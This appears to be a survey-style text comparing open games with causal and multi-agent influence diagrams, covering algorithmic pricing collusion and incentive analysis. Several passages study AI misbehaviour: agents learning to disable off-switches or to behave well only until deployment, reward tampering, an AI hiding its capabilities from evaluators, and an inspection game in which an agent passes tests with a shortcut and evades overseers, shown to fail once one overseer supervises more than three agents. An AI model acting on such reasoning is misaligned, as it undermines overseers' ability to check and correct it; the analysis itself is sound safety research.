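The engine can also help improve strategies if "evaluate" returns a payoff instead of a verdict. An optimiser outside the game then repeatedly adjusts the strategy to raise its payoff. The strategy and its payoff pass through the top boundary of the parametrised lens. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues call whatever is connected at this boundary a controller, which can be a player choosing a best response or an algorithm such as gradient descent.

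The backward pass already performs much of the calculation in dynamic programming, a method for making decisions over time that works out each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. Suppose a shop earns £10 a day, and the owner values each day's income at 90 per cent of the previous day's. A lens for one day sends today's state forward to tomorrow, and turns tomorrow's value V into today's value, 10 + 0.9V. Repeated passes from an initial guess of 0 give 10, 19, 27.1 and so on, approaching the true value of 100 and reducing the error by a tenth each time.

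This calculation gives the value of one fixed policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. The optimiser then improves the policy, and the lenses recalculate its value. Repeating these two steps leads to an optimal policy in a finite problem with discounting and one decision-maker.

Hedges tried this in 2019 on a model of environmental cooperation that he worked on with Wolfram Barfuss. In a prosperous state, the players face a social dilemma over whether to invest in the environment. If the environment collapses, they are punished and must wait for it to recover. The program's values matched those of an existing Matlab implementation. But after 200 rounds, the hidden memory in the lenses had grown to about 5 gigabytes, because each composition pairs the old memory with a new one and so multiplies the number of possible contents.

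Later programs combined games written in Haskell with RLlib, a Python library for reinforcement learning (algorithms that learn policies by trial and error). The software company Tweag (2022) describes one of them, a library called Learning Games, with the prisoner's dilemma as an example.

The CyberCat Institute distinguishes two ways of learning with several players. One is to hold one firm's pricing policy fixed and train the other firm. The trained firm then faces an ordinary dynamic programming problem, and the strong convergence guarantees still apply. The result is a best response to the rival's fixed policy, but not necessarily an equilibrium, because the rival may want to change its policy.

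If both firms learn at once, most of those guarantees no longer hold. Each firm's best policy changes whenever its rival updates, so the learners may cycle forever, as alternating best responses do in matching pennies. Even if both policies stop changing, they may not be best responses to each other. The CyberCat Institute reports that simultaneous learning usually works very well in practice, but gives no figures. The original version of the engine can still check whether the learned policies form an equilibrium.

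### Pricing, blockchains and airline tickets

The most detailed published application concerns pricing algorithms. Earlier experiments had found that simple learning algorithms can settle on high prices without being told to collude. According to the CyberCat Institute, Philipp Zahn and Nicolas Eschenbaum combined the Open Game Engine with RLlib for a paper on this subject. The description matches *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022).

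The paper asks whether collusion survives when firms train their algorithms separately and then use them in a real market. In the main simulation, two firms repeatedly choose from 20 prices after seeing both prices from the previous period. Each uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected long-run reward from every price in every situation. Training stops when neither firm's preferred price has changed for 100,000 periods, which happened in over 99 per cent of runs. The authors measure collusion by

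M = (π̄ − π^N) / (π^C − π^N),

where π̄ is the firms' average joint profit, π^N is their joint profit in the one-period Nash equilibrium, and π^C is the most they could earn together. M is therefore 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under perfect collusion.

They then paired algorithms that had trained against different rivals or under different market conditions. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices returned to roughly the one-period equilibrium. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the algorithms had adapted too closely to the rivals they trained with. Further learning could restore collusion, but it took so many periods that the researchers doubt it would be feasible in a real market. Collusion survived in some settings when each algorithm could react only to its own past price, which forced it to learn simpler patterns. The researchers therefore advise regulators to look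 for coordination in how firms design their algorithms.

The paper gives the demand function, the learning rule and the main parameters, so other researchers can rebuild the simulation and check the result. They could do so without open games, because the model is a standard repeated pricing game. The study shows that the software can support economic research, but it does not test whether open games make that research easier or more accurate. The findings come from a simple learning algorithm and may not hold for more capable ones.

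There is less evidence for blockchain applications. Blockchain protocols depend on rules that reward strangers for behaving honestly, so their designers need to know whether anyone could profit by breaking the rules. Hedges and Zahn are affiliated with 20squares, a company that works on this kind of mechanism design. In *Bayesian open games*, they and Bolt report that their library was practical for modelling blockchain protocols, auctions and governance. The paper contains no blockchain model or results and leaves the case studies to later publications, so the paper's only evidence for this claim is the developers' assessment of their own tool.

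In June 2025, the CyberCat Institute described a six-month pilot project with an unnamed major airline. The project uses the engine to set ticket prices that change over time and take competitors into account. Connecting flights give the market a natural compositional structure, since the same flight can form part of many journeys. The institute therefore expects its method to outperform traditional modelling, but its account includes no prices, revenue figures or comparison with another method that an outsider could check.

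## How causal influence diagrams identify incentives

An open game describes how a component would respond in any surroundings. Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems more often start from the surroundings. They draw a causal influence diagram (CID), a graph of what influences what, and look for paths through which a system could gain by learning or changing something.

### Nodes, links and policies

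Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a CID as a graph of arrows, with no cycles, that has three kinds of node:

- A chance node is a variable that the agent does not choose directly, such as the weather.
- A decision node is a variable whose value the agent chooses.
- A utility node is a number that the agent tries to maximise. No arrows leave it.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable influences another. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the variable at the start of the arrow when it decides. The diagram contains no numbers, so to calculate anything, a modeller must add a function for each chance and utility node and a probability distribution for everything the diagram leaves out. The agent then supplies the function for the decision node by adopting a policy, the equivalent of a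 strategy in game theory.

Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has made it good at its objective. Their definitions assume an optimal policy and a single decision.

### Four kinds of incentive

In a blog post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the incentives with Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. He knows the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The weather influences the forecast and the grass, and the sprinkler influences the grass. To add numbers, suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, the forecast is right nine times out of ten, green grass is worth 3, and running the sprinkler costs 1. The grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Mr Jones should then run the sprinkler only when the forecast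 is dry, which gives him an expected utility of 2.35.

A variable has value of information if knowing it before the decision would raise the agent's expected utility. Without the forecast, Mr Jones would do best to water every day, for a utility of 2, so the forecast is worth 0.35 to him. Seeing the actual weather would raise his utility further, to 2.5. To test for value of information, we draw an information link from the variable to the decision, unless one already exists. We then check whether the variable can provide any information about the agent's utility when we already know the decision and all the agent's other observations.

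A rule called d-separation answers this question from the graph. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction, but some nodes block it. A node in the middle of a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y) blocks the path if we know its value. A node where two arrows meet (X → W ← Y) blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of something it influences. A fork at the weather links the forecast to the grass, and Mr Jones does not observe the weather, so the forecast can be useful. The newspaper's only link to the rest of the diagram is its arrow into the sprinkler decision. From there, the decision blocks one path to the grass and the forecast blocks the other, so the newspaper is useless to him.

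There is a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision while the policy stays fixed. If something turned a dry day into a rainy one, the forecast would probably change, and Mr Jones would leave the sprinkler off. The graphical test first deletes every information link that d-separation shows to be useless, which in this example is the link from the newspaper. It then checks for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision.

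A variable has value of control if the agent would gain by choosing how it behaves. If Mr Jones could make it rain every day, he would get a utility of 3. He would also gain from controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate. The test is whether there is a path of arrows from the variable to a utility node, again after deleting the useless links.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X only if it can also influence X through its decision. The definition splits the decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy alone would change the agent's expected utility. On a day with a dry forecast, running the sprinkler is worth 2 to Mr Jones. If he paid for the water but the grass grew as though the sprinkler were off, he would get only 0.3 − 1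 = −0.7, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the grass. The graphical test is whether a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node, or ends at X if X is itself a utility node.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Forecast | yes | yes | yes | no |
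| Newspaper | no | no | no | no |
| Grass | no | no | yes | yes |

A variable can have a response incentive but no value of information, or the reverse. In another example from Everitt, Carey and their co-authors, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race influences which school a student attends. The school influences the grade, but gender does not. Race has no value of information because it would not improve the prediction once the model has the school. There is still a response incentive on race, because a change of race could change the school and so the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, which means that changing the attribute would change some decisions. Removing the school from the model's inputs removes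 this incentive, but race then gains value of information, so a model with another input that indicated race would use it.

### What the graph can settle

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if a graph that fails it cannot have the incentive, whatever functions and probabilities the modeller adds. It is complete if every graph that passes has the incentive for at least one choice of functions and probabilities. The tests therefore rule out every case that can be ruled out from the graph alone.

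The proof for instrumental control is short. If no path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node, then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the agent gains nothing by influencing X. If such a path exists, we can make each variable on it copy the one before and set utility equal to the last value. The agent can then raise its utility only by changing X.

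A possible incentive may still be weak or absent. If Mr Jones's forecast were right only 60 per cent of the time, he would do best to water every day regardless of the forecast, so it would be worth nothing. At 70 per cent it would be worth 0.05, and at 90 per cent it is worth 0.35. All three cases have the same diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strengths of different incentives.

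They also acknowledge that the modeller has to know the graph. If the modeller leaves out an arrow, a sound test can rule out an incentive that exists. This is less of a problem for parts of the graph that the designers control, such as what the system observes and what it is rewarded for, than for causal relationships that change over time, which are hard to express in these diagrams.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

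Suppose an algorithm recommends posts to a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. The designers want it to match the user's interests, but not to use polarising posts to make the user easier to predict. In the diagram from Everitt and colleagues, the user's original opinions influence a model of those opinions, and the algorithm observes this model. The algorithm's choice of posts influences clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions.

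The later opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility node, so the algorithm can have an instrumental control incentive on them. It has no such incentive on the original opinions, because no arrow runs from the posts to them. Everitt and colleagues give no numbers, so this example assumes the algorithm shows either 100 balanced posts, which leave the user moderate, or 100 polarising posts, which make the user extreme. The table gives the number of clicks for each combination of posts and later opinions.

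| | Moderate user | Extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced posts | 50 | 30 |
| Polarising posts | 40 | 70 |

Balanced posts get 50 clicks and polarising posts get 70, so an optimal algorithm shows polarising posts. If the user's opinions instead developed as they would after balanced posts, the polarising posts would get only 40 clicks. The algorithm therefore gains 30 clicks by changing the user's opinions.

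The proposed redesign rewards the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model makes the predictions from the user's original opinions. Posts still influence later opinions, but no arrow runs from later opinions to the reward, so the path through them is gone. The algorithm now compares the two entries for a moderate user, 50 and 40, and chooses balanced posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like.

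The redesign works only if the predictions are based on the user's original opinions. A model trained on people who had read a series of polarising posts would predict 70 clicks, because those readers' opinions had already changed. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same. If moderate users clicked on 60 polarising posts instead of 40, the redesigned algorithm would show polarising posts, and its users would still become extreme. This change in opinions would be a side effect, which the definition of an instrumental control incentive is designed to exclude.

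### Testing the diagrams on learning algorithms

The same method can show how the choice of training algorithm affects incentives. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, summarises a study of agents whose actions a person can override or interrupt. For each algorithm, the researchers drew a diagram with the causal links that its learning rule takes into account.

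Evolutionary methods keep whichever policies score best, so they take every causal link into account. According to the diagrams, they have an incentive to disable the off-switch and to hide what the policy would do. Q-learning, the method in the pricing study, updates its estimates as though its next action will always be the best one available. It therefore ignores interruptions and has neither incentive. One version of SARSA, a related algorithm, has an incentive to disable the off-switch but not to hide its policy.

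Experiments in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments, confirmed these predictions. In one, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before being deployed, and agents trained with the evolutionary methods learned to behave well only until deployment. The causal structure of a gridworld is fully known, so these experiments do not show how well the method works when researchers have to guess the graph.

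Everitt and colleagues also use diagrams to compare remedies for reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by changing how the reward is calculated. Researchers had developed several remedies without causal analysis, but each one cuts a causal link that would otherwise give the agent an instrumental control incentive on its reward function. The redesign does the same for the incentive on users' opinions.

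### When other decisions adapt

The four tests cover only one decision. A modeller with several decisions can treat an agent's whole policy as a single decision, but then the diagram no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to, and this works only for one agent. Alternatively, the modeller can hold every other policy fixed and study the remaining decision. Everitt, Fox and their co-authors point out that this can give the wrong answer, because other agents may change their policies. For example, if an adversary learns that an agent has more information, it may become more cautious, and the agent may end up worse off than before.

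Actor-critic learning, for example, is a training method in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor tries to get a high score, and the critic tries to predict the real reward. If we hold the critic's scores fixed, the actor's action affects its score directly, and no path to the score runs through the state of the world. The test therefore finds no instrumental control incentive on the state. In training, however, the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states, so the actor behaves as though it were trying to control the state.

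Everitt and colleagues suggest using the single-decision tests only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change in question. For one agent with several decisions, the Causal Incentives Working Group lists a complete test for value of information. The test covers chance nodes and requires the agent to have "sufficient recall", a weaker condition than remembering everything.

### Several agents in one diagram

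Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, assign each decision and utility node to one of several agents, producing a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID). They mainly ask which decisions an agent has to know about to make its own. Koller and Milch (2003) is a journal article with the same title.

In their example, Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the sea, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden blocks the view. She can secretly poison it. Bob sees whether the tree is sick and can pay for a tree doctor, who makes the tree less likely to die. Alice then sees whether the doctor came and decides whether to build the patio.

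A decision D relies on another decision D′ if changing the policy at D′ can make an optimal policy at D no longer optimal. Alice's decision about the poison relies on Bob's, because poisoning the tree is less useful if he will call the doctor. Bob's decision does not rely on hers, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and the cause of the sickness does not affect whether the tree will die.

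The graphical test for this is similar to the one for value of information. We add an imaginary node, representing the policy at D′, with an arrow into D′. We then check whether this node would be informative about the utility that D can affect, given D and what the agent observes when making decision D. Koller and Milch prove that this test is also sound and complete.

An agent may need to know another agent's policy even after seeing its move. In a simple card game, one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player sees the bet but not the card. The second player needs to know the first player's policy to work out what a bet reveals about the card.

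These relationships give an order in which to solve the game. In the tree example, we solve Bob's decision first, then Alice's patio decision, and then her poison decision. Ordinary backward induction, which would start with the patio as the last decision in time, does not apply because Alice cannot see the tree's health and Bob cannot see whether she poisoned it. If decisions rely on each other in a cycle, we solve them together as one step. Koller and Milch prove that the solutions combine into a Nash equilibrium of the whole game if each agent remembers its earlier decisions and observations.

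One test of the method used a game in which landowners along a new road each decide what to build. Each owner sees what stands immediately to the north on both sides of the road, and cares about the neighbouring plots and the plot opposite. Each decision relies only on the decisions for the plot opposite and the plot directly to the south, so the game splits into pairs of opposite plots. With four owners, the payoff table has more than 10²⁷ entries. The method solved a game with 34 owners, whose tree has 3⁶⁸ endpoints, in about 1 hour and 21 minutes.

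The saving comes from the structure of the road. If every decision relied on every other, the method would have to solve the whole game in one step. A simple MAID can also be exponentially larger than the game tree when different moves lead to very different continuations, because it includes every variable in every case instead of giving each continuation its own branch.

### Subgames that a tree does not show

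In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), Hammond, Fox and colleagues use the same relationships to define subgames. A MAID subgame contains every variable and decision that could affect the optimal policies inside it, so we can solve it on its own. Subgame perfection is then defined for MAIDs as it is for game trees. Converting a game tree into a MAID preserves its Nash equilibria, but the MAID can have more subgames.

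*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* describes a shop that knows its stock level and charges either full or half price. A customer sees the price and knows how much they want the product, but does not know the stock level. Suppose the prices are 10 and 5. Suppose too that three quarters of customers are keen and value the product at 12, the rest value it at 7, and an overstocked shop pays 4 in rent if it makes no sale.

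A keen customer might plan to buy only at half price. The shop would then sell nothing at full price, so it would charge 5, and the customer would gain 7. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the customer's threat to refuse full price is not credible, because a keen customer who faced that price would gain 2 by paying it. If keen customers buy at full price, the shop earns 7.5 on average, or 6.5 when it is overstocked, so it should charge full price.

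In the game tree, information sets link the customer's branching points across stock levels, and the shop's across customers. The only subgame is the whole game, so subgame perfection does not rule out the threat. In the MAID, no arrow runs from the stock level to the customer's utility, and the customer's decision forms a subgame for each price, so subgame perfection rules out the threat. Classical game theory can also rule it out in the tree by using perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because a keen customer gains by buying at full price whatever they believe about the stock.

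Subgame perfection does not help when decisions depend on each other in a cycle, so Hammond and colleagues also define trembling hand perfect equilibria for MAIDs, which must hold even if the other agents occasionally make mistakes. In their example, two governments use algorithms to decide whether to launch cyber-attacks. Attacking is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side attacks. In one equilibrium both governments attack, and in another both hold back. Only the first is trembling hand perfect, because even a small chance of an accidental attack makes attacking the better choice.

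### Interventions before and after agents adapt

A causal diagram should also predict what happens when someone intervenes in a game. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond and his co-authors distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made after.

Their 2021 paper illustrates the difference with a game. A hiring algorithm has information on whether an applicant has a degree, but not on whether they are hard-working. Degrees are easier for hard-working people to get. Suppose only hard-working people go to university and the algorithm hires only graduates. If a government then gives everyone a degree after the policies are fixed, the algorithm hires everyone. If the company knows about the scheme when it chooses its policy, a degree no longer gives it any information about an applicant, and the company will want a different rule.

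Hammond and his co-authors represent both kinds of intervention in one graph by adding a node for the rule behind each variable, including each agent's policy. An intervention on these extra nodes happens before the agents choose, so they can adapt to it, while an intervention on an ordinary node happens afterwards. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to interventions that only some agents can see, for instance if applicants knew about the free degrees and the company did not.

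### Agents with different beliefs about the game

A MAID normally assumes that the diagram is common knowledge, but an AI system under evaluation may be wrong about what its evaluators are testing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) studies a hypothetical case of this kind. An AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports either high or low capabilities, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system's payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not.

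The human is testing for honesty and can see the system's true capabilities. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The system believes the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and can see only its report. In the game the system imagines, the human gets 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities.

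The real game has an equilibrium in which the system reports truthfully and the human deploys it if it does. The imagined game has an equilibrium in which the system always reports low capabilities and the human deploys it when it does. The human's expected payoff from deploying is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is more than zero. If each side follows its equilibrium strategy from the game it believes it is playing, a highly capable system hides its capabilities, and the human sees the lie and does not deploy the system. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game.

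Foxabbott and colleagues represent the situation with an incomplete-information MAID, which is a set of possible models, each containing a MAID and the probability each agent assigns to each model. Two models are enough here, one true and one false. In the true model, the human is certain that the true model is correct, while the system is certain that the false one is. In the false model, both are certain that the false model is correct. Because each model includes the agents' beliefs about the models, these two also specify what the system believes about the human's beliefs, and so on without end.

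Harsanyi's approach to private information cannot represent this case if all beliefs must come from one shared prior. The system assigns the true model zero probability in every situation, so the shared prior would also have to assign it zero probability. The human's certainty that the model is true could not come from such a prior.

Nash equilibria still exist under standard conditions, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that they can be implausible. The real human is certain that the imagined game is not taking place, so any behaviour there counts as a best response, even deploying at random. The system would then have to expect random behaviour from a human it believes to be rational. Their alternative gives each agent a finite chain of beliefs and works up from the bottom:

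1. The system assumes that the human expects truthful reports.
2. In the imagined game, such a human would deploy the system only if it reported low capabilities.
3. The system therefore always reports low capabilities.
4. The real human predicts this, checks the report against the true capabilities, and deploys the system only if they match.

Every step is a best response to the beliefs at that level. The modeller has to supply the starting assumption in step 1 and the diagram each agent has in mind. For a real AI system, finding out which game it believes it is playing may be the hardest part. Foxabbott and colleagues hope their framework will help with the related open problem of training a system to report what it knows when its model of the world differs from ours.

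## One AI incentive problem as a classical game, an influence diagram and an open game

Suppose an AI agent has to fix a bug in a program. It can fix the bug properly or take a shortcut by making the program return the answers the tests expect. An overseer then either accepts the code or checks it. Checking takes time but always catches a shortcut, and a caught agent receives a penalty. In the table below, the left payoff is the agent's and the right is the overseer's.

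| | Overseer does not check | Overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does full work | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Agent takes the shortcut | 2, −2 | −1, 0 |

Economists call this an inspection game. It has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one player would gain by switching. The agent does better by taking the shortcut if the overseer doesn't check (a payoff of 2 rather than 1) and by doing the full work if the overseer does (1 rather than −1). The overseer does better by checking if the agent takes the shortcut (0 rather than −2) and by not checking if the agent does the full work (2 rather than 1).

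In the mixed equilibrium, the agent does full work with probability p and the overseer checks with probability q. Players randomise only between moves that give them the same expected payoff. For the agent, full work gives 1 and the shortcut gives −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q, and these are equal when q = 1/3. For the overseer, checking gives p and not checking gives 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, and these are equal when p = 2/3. If either player chose one move with certainty, the other would have a single best reply, so this is the only equilibrium. The agent's expected payoff is 1 and the overseer's is 2/3. Undetected shortcuts occur in 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of tasks.

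Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs, so a harsher penalty for the agent changes only how often the overseer checks. If the agent's payoff for a caught shortcut is −4 instead of −1, the overseer checks with probability 1/6 instead of 1/3. The agent still does full work two thirds of the time, and undetected shortcuts rise from 4/18 to 5/18 of tasks. Reducing the payoff the overseer loses by checking works better. If that loss were 0.5 smaller, the agent would do full work five times out of six.

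*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same trade-off between a "solver", which may give a persuasive but wrong answer, and an "auditor". In the paper's equilibrium, the probability of an audit is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by its loss if caught. Here the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, so the formula also gives 1/3.

### Showing the overseer what the agent did

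Now suppose the overseer gets a log that shows whether the agent took the shortcut. The overseer still has to decide whether to run a check, since only a check removes the faulty code. The overseer now has four strategies.

| | Never check | Check only after a shortcut | Check only after full work | Always check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full work | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Shortcut | 2, −2 | −1, 0 | 2, −2 | −1, 0 |

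The overseer's best reply is to leave full work unchecked and to check a shortcut. An agent that expects this gets 1 from full work and −1 from the shortcut, so it does the full work. This is the only pure equilibrium. The overseer now gets 2 instead of 2/3, and no check takes place.

The game also has mixed equilibria, in which the overseer would check a shortcut with some probability between 1/3 and 1. Any such plan deters the agent from taking the shortcut, so the overseer never has to carry it out. Subgame perfection excludes these equilibria because an overseer who saw a shortcut would always gain by checking.

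In classical game theory, this redesign requires a new payoff table, although its eight cells only repeat the four old pairs of payoffs. A game tree with the agent at the root is easier to change, because the analyst only has to separate the overseer's two branching points, which an information set had grouped together. A tree with the overseer at the root is equally correct for the original game, but the analyst would have to redraw all of it.

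A MAID of the original problem has one decision node and one utility node for each player, with arrows from both decisions to both utilities. The redesign adds one information link from the agent's decision to the overseer's and keeps the payoff functions the same.

For the open game, we cut the string diagram just to the right of the agent. The agent is a decision of type (1,1) → (X,ℝ), where X = {full, shortcut}. Everything else is in a component H: (X,ℝ) → (1,1), which takes the agent's action and returns the agent's payoff. Inside H, the wire from the agent goes only to the payoff box. In the redesigned component H′, a dot copies the action and sends one copy to the overseer. *The game semantics of game theory* explains that a decision without an observation is a decision whose observation has only one possible value, so the overseer's old decision is a special case of the new one. H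 and H′ have the same type, so the analyst can replace H with H′ without changing the agent's component.

The original theory of open games is enough to find the pure equilibrium with H′. With H, it correctly gives no pure equilibrium, and the analyst needs the Bayesian open games of Bolt and colleagues to represent the random choices.

This redesign requires one small change in each of the tree, the MAID and the open game. The open game also separates the agent from whatever might replace the overseer. The agent's payoff is 1 from full work and 2 − 3c from a shortcut, where c is the probability of being caught, so it does full work whenever c is greater than 1/3. An analyst can work this out once and then attach any oversight scheme of the same type. For example, two overseers who each check independently with probability q catch a shortcut with probability 1 − (1 − q)², so each has to check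 slightly more than 18 per cent of the time.

### What an analyst can learn before choosing payoffs

Without numbers, the payoff table only lists the strategies. The game tree also shows the order of moves and the subgames. In the original problem, the only subgame is the whole game. With the log, a subgame starts after each of the agent's actions, so backward induction works for any payoffs.

An analyst can also use the MAID to see which decisions have to be solved together. In the original problem, each decision relies on the other, so neither can be solved first. With the log, the overseer can see the agent's action and no longer needs to know its policy, so we can solve the overseer's decision first and then the agent's. Koller and Milch contrast these two cases with a third, in which the players move simultaneously but one of them does not care what the other does. In the inspection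 problem, this would be the case if checks had no consequences for the agent. The MAID would then have no arrow from the check to the agent's utility, and we could conclude before choosing any payoffs that checking cannot deter shortcuts.

The single-decision incentive tests also apply if we hold the overseer's policy fixed. In the original diagram, no path runs from the agent's action to the check, so the agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive on the check. The log creates such a path, which makes the incentive possible. With our payoffs it does not exist, because an agent that does full work gets 1 whether or not the overseer checks. It would exist if a check delayed the agent and reduced this payoff to 0.5, since the agent would then gain by avoiding checks.

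However, holding a policy fixed can give misleading numbers. If the agent kept doing full work two thirds of the time, the log would raise the overseer's payoff from 2/3 to 4/3. The actual increase is twice as large, from 2/3 to 2, because the agent stops taking shortcuts once the overseer can see them.

The string diagram of the open game gives much the same information as the MAID, and its types also show which components can replace each other. But there seems to be no published theorem that lets an analyst identify an incentive from a string diagram alone. The analyst has to choose payoffs and calculate, or prove a result for the particular component, as we did for the agent and its probability of being caught.

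### Many agents and overseers

Open games are supposed to have an advantage with large models. To test this, suppose a company runs n separate agent–overseer pairs without a log. A single payoff table for the whole company has 4ⁿ pure strategy profiles, which for ten pairs is 1,048,576 profiles with 20 payoffs each. The open game is n copies of one diagram side by side. Since the pairs do not affect each other, an analyst can check each one separately, which for ten pairs means 40 profiles.

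The comparison is unfair to classical game theory, because an analyst would notice that the pairs are separate and solve one small table. It also gives open games no advantage over MAIDs. The MAID consists of n unconnected pieces, so its size grows in proportion to n. No decision relies on a decision in another pair, so Koller and Milch's method solves each pair separately. Their method also finds the equilibria, whereas the Open Game Engine only checks a profile that the user supplies.

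A harder test is to connect the pairs through one overseer who is responsible for n agents but has time for only one check. Each task has the same payoffs as before, and the overseer's payoff is the sum over all tasks. To deter an agent, the overseer must check it with probability at least 1/3. With two agents, the overseer can check each with probability 1/3, and each agent does full work two thirds of the time, as before.

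With four agents, the overseer cannot check each one with probability 1/3, so at least one prefers the shortcut. Checking an agent that always takes the shortcut gains the overseer 2, more than checking one that sometimes does full work. The overseer therefore never checks agents that sometimes do full work, so they too would prefer the shortcut. In every equilibrium, all four agents always take the shortcut. Oversight thus fails completely once there are more than three agents, rather than weakening gradually as the company adds them.

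Neither notation divides this problem into smaller ones. In the MAID, each agent's decision relies on the overseer's, and the overseer's relies on all of theirs, so we have to solve all n + 1 decisions together. Koller and Milch say their most pressing algorithmic question is whether the structure inside such a group can be exploited. In the open game, a proposed equilibrium is still easy to verify. If all four agents take the shortcut and the overseer checks one at random, each agent gets 1.25 from the shortcut and would get 1 from full work. The overseer gets −6 from checking any one agent and would get −8 from checking none, so nobody gains by deviating. But the open game gives us no method for finding this profile or for proving that no other kind of equilibrium exists.

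### A point-by-point comparison

| | Classical games | Influence diagrams | Open games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable parts | analysts reuse parts by hand | an analyst can change one node's function or fix one policy | any component can replace another of the same type |
| General incentive criteria | none based on a graph | complete tests for single decisions, and a test for which decisions rely on each other | none known |
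| Interventions and counterfactuals | a new game for each intervention | definitions for interventions before and after agents adapt, and for counterfactuals | replacement of a component, but no general theory |
| Equilibrium refinements | the widest range | subgame perfect and trembling hand perfect | subgame perfect, with extra structure |
| Differing beliefs | usually private information with a shared prior | models of agents who disagree about the game itself | private information with a shared prior |
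| Software | Gambit | PyCID | Open Game Engine |

Replacing a part of an open game preserves the description of the other parts but not the equilibrium. When H′ replaces H, the agent's component stays the same, but the agent behaves differently. Ghani's work on approximation also covers replacing a component with a similar one, with weaker guarantees when moves are sequential.

The notations treat interventions differently. Suppose a company suddenly requires a check on every task. If the agent does not know about the rule, it continues to do full work two thirds of the time, and the overseer's payoff is 2/3. If it knows, it always does full work, and the overseer's payoff is 1. The causal version of a MAID represents both cases in one graph. In an open game, we can replace the overseer with a function that always outputs "check", then either keep the agent's old strategy or find its new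 best response. This gives the same two payoffs, but the analyst has to keep track of which calculation answers which question.

Counterfactual questions require another step. If the code fails in use and the company wants to know whether a check would have prevented the failure, it has to infer from the failure what the agent probably did, then recalculate the result with a check added. Causal games define this calculation, but open games have no standard equivalent.

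Beliefs matter because an agent responds to the checks it expects. If the agent wrongly believes that the overseer checks one task in ten, it expects a payoff of 1.7 from a shortcut and always takes it. Bayesian open games assume a shared prior, so they do not directly cover players who disagree in this way. Influence diagrams can represent mistaken beliefs in more than one way. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* describes a language for uncertainty about other agents' models of the world. The language is as expressive as Bayesian games, but its developers argue that it is more compact and natural. It also separates what an agent should do from what others expect it to do.

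The software reflects these differences. According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, the Python package PyCID analyses single-agent and multi-agent influence diagrams. The Open Game Engine is better suited to running many variations of a model, because its models are programs.

This is also central to Hedges' argument for open games. In the summary of a talk for the Foresight Institute, he calls compositional game theory "inherently scalable" and says that normal-form and extensive-form games are unsuitable for anything beyond toy problems. He wants modellers to write games directly as code and reuse the components. He concedes that the tools are still too intimidating for the specialists who should be using them, and that there is a mathematical gap in games that branch on a random variable with infinitely many possible values.

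The inspection problem supports only part of this argument. A reusable agent component helped when we changed the oversight scheme, but MAIDs, which Hedges's comparison leaves out, also avoid the exponential growth of tables and trees.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues worry that training schemes often shape incentives in subtle ways and may give agents reasons to avoid correction, manipulate users or influence their own learning. A designer who shares this worry may know which variables affect which others long before knowing any payoffs. The influence diagram is then the better choice, because it can rule out an incentive without the payoffs and an open game cannot. The case for open games is stronger when a team needs to build and compare many versions of a large model whose payoffs it can estimate.

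### When games compete for resources

The shared overseer has time for only one check. Zhu (2026) argues in *Game Petri Nets* that existing ways of composing games handle such resource limits badly. A Petri net is a diagram of a process in which circles called places hold tokens. A step can happen only when the places leading into it hold enough tokens, and it uses up these tokens and produces new ones. Zhu attaches games to some of the places. The outcome of each game determines which tokens it produces, and these tokens can start, delay or block later games. In the inspection problem, one token could represent the overseer's free time, and another could mark a piece of code as having passed a check.

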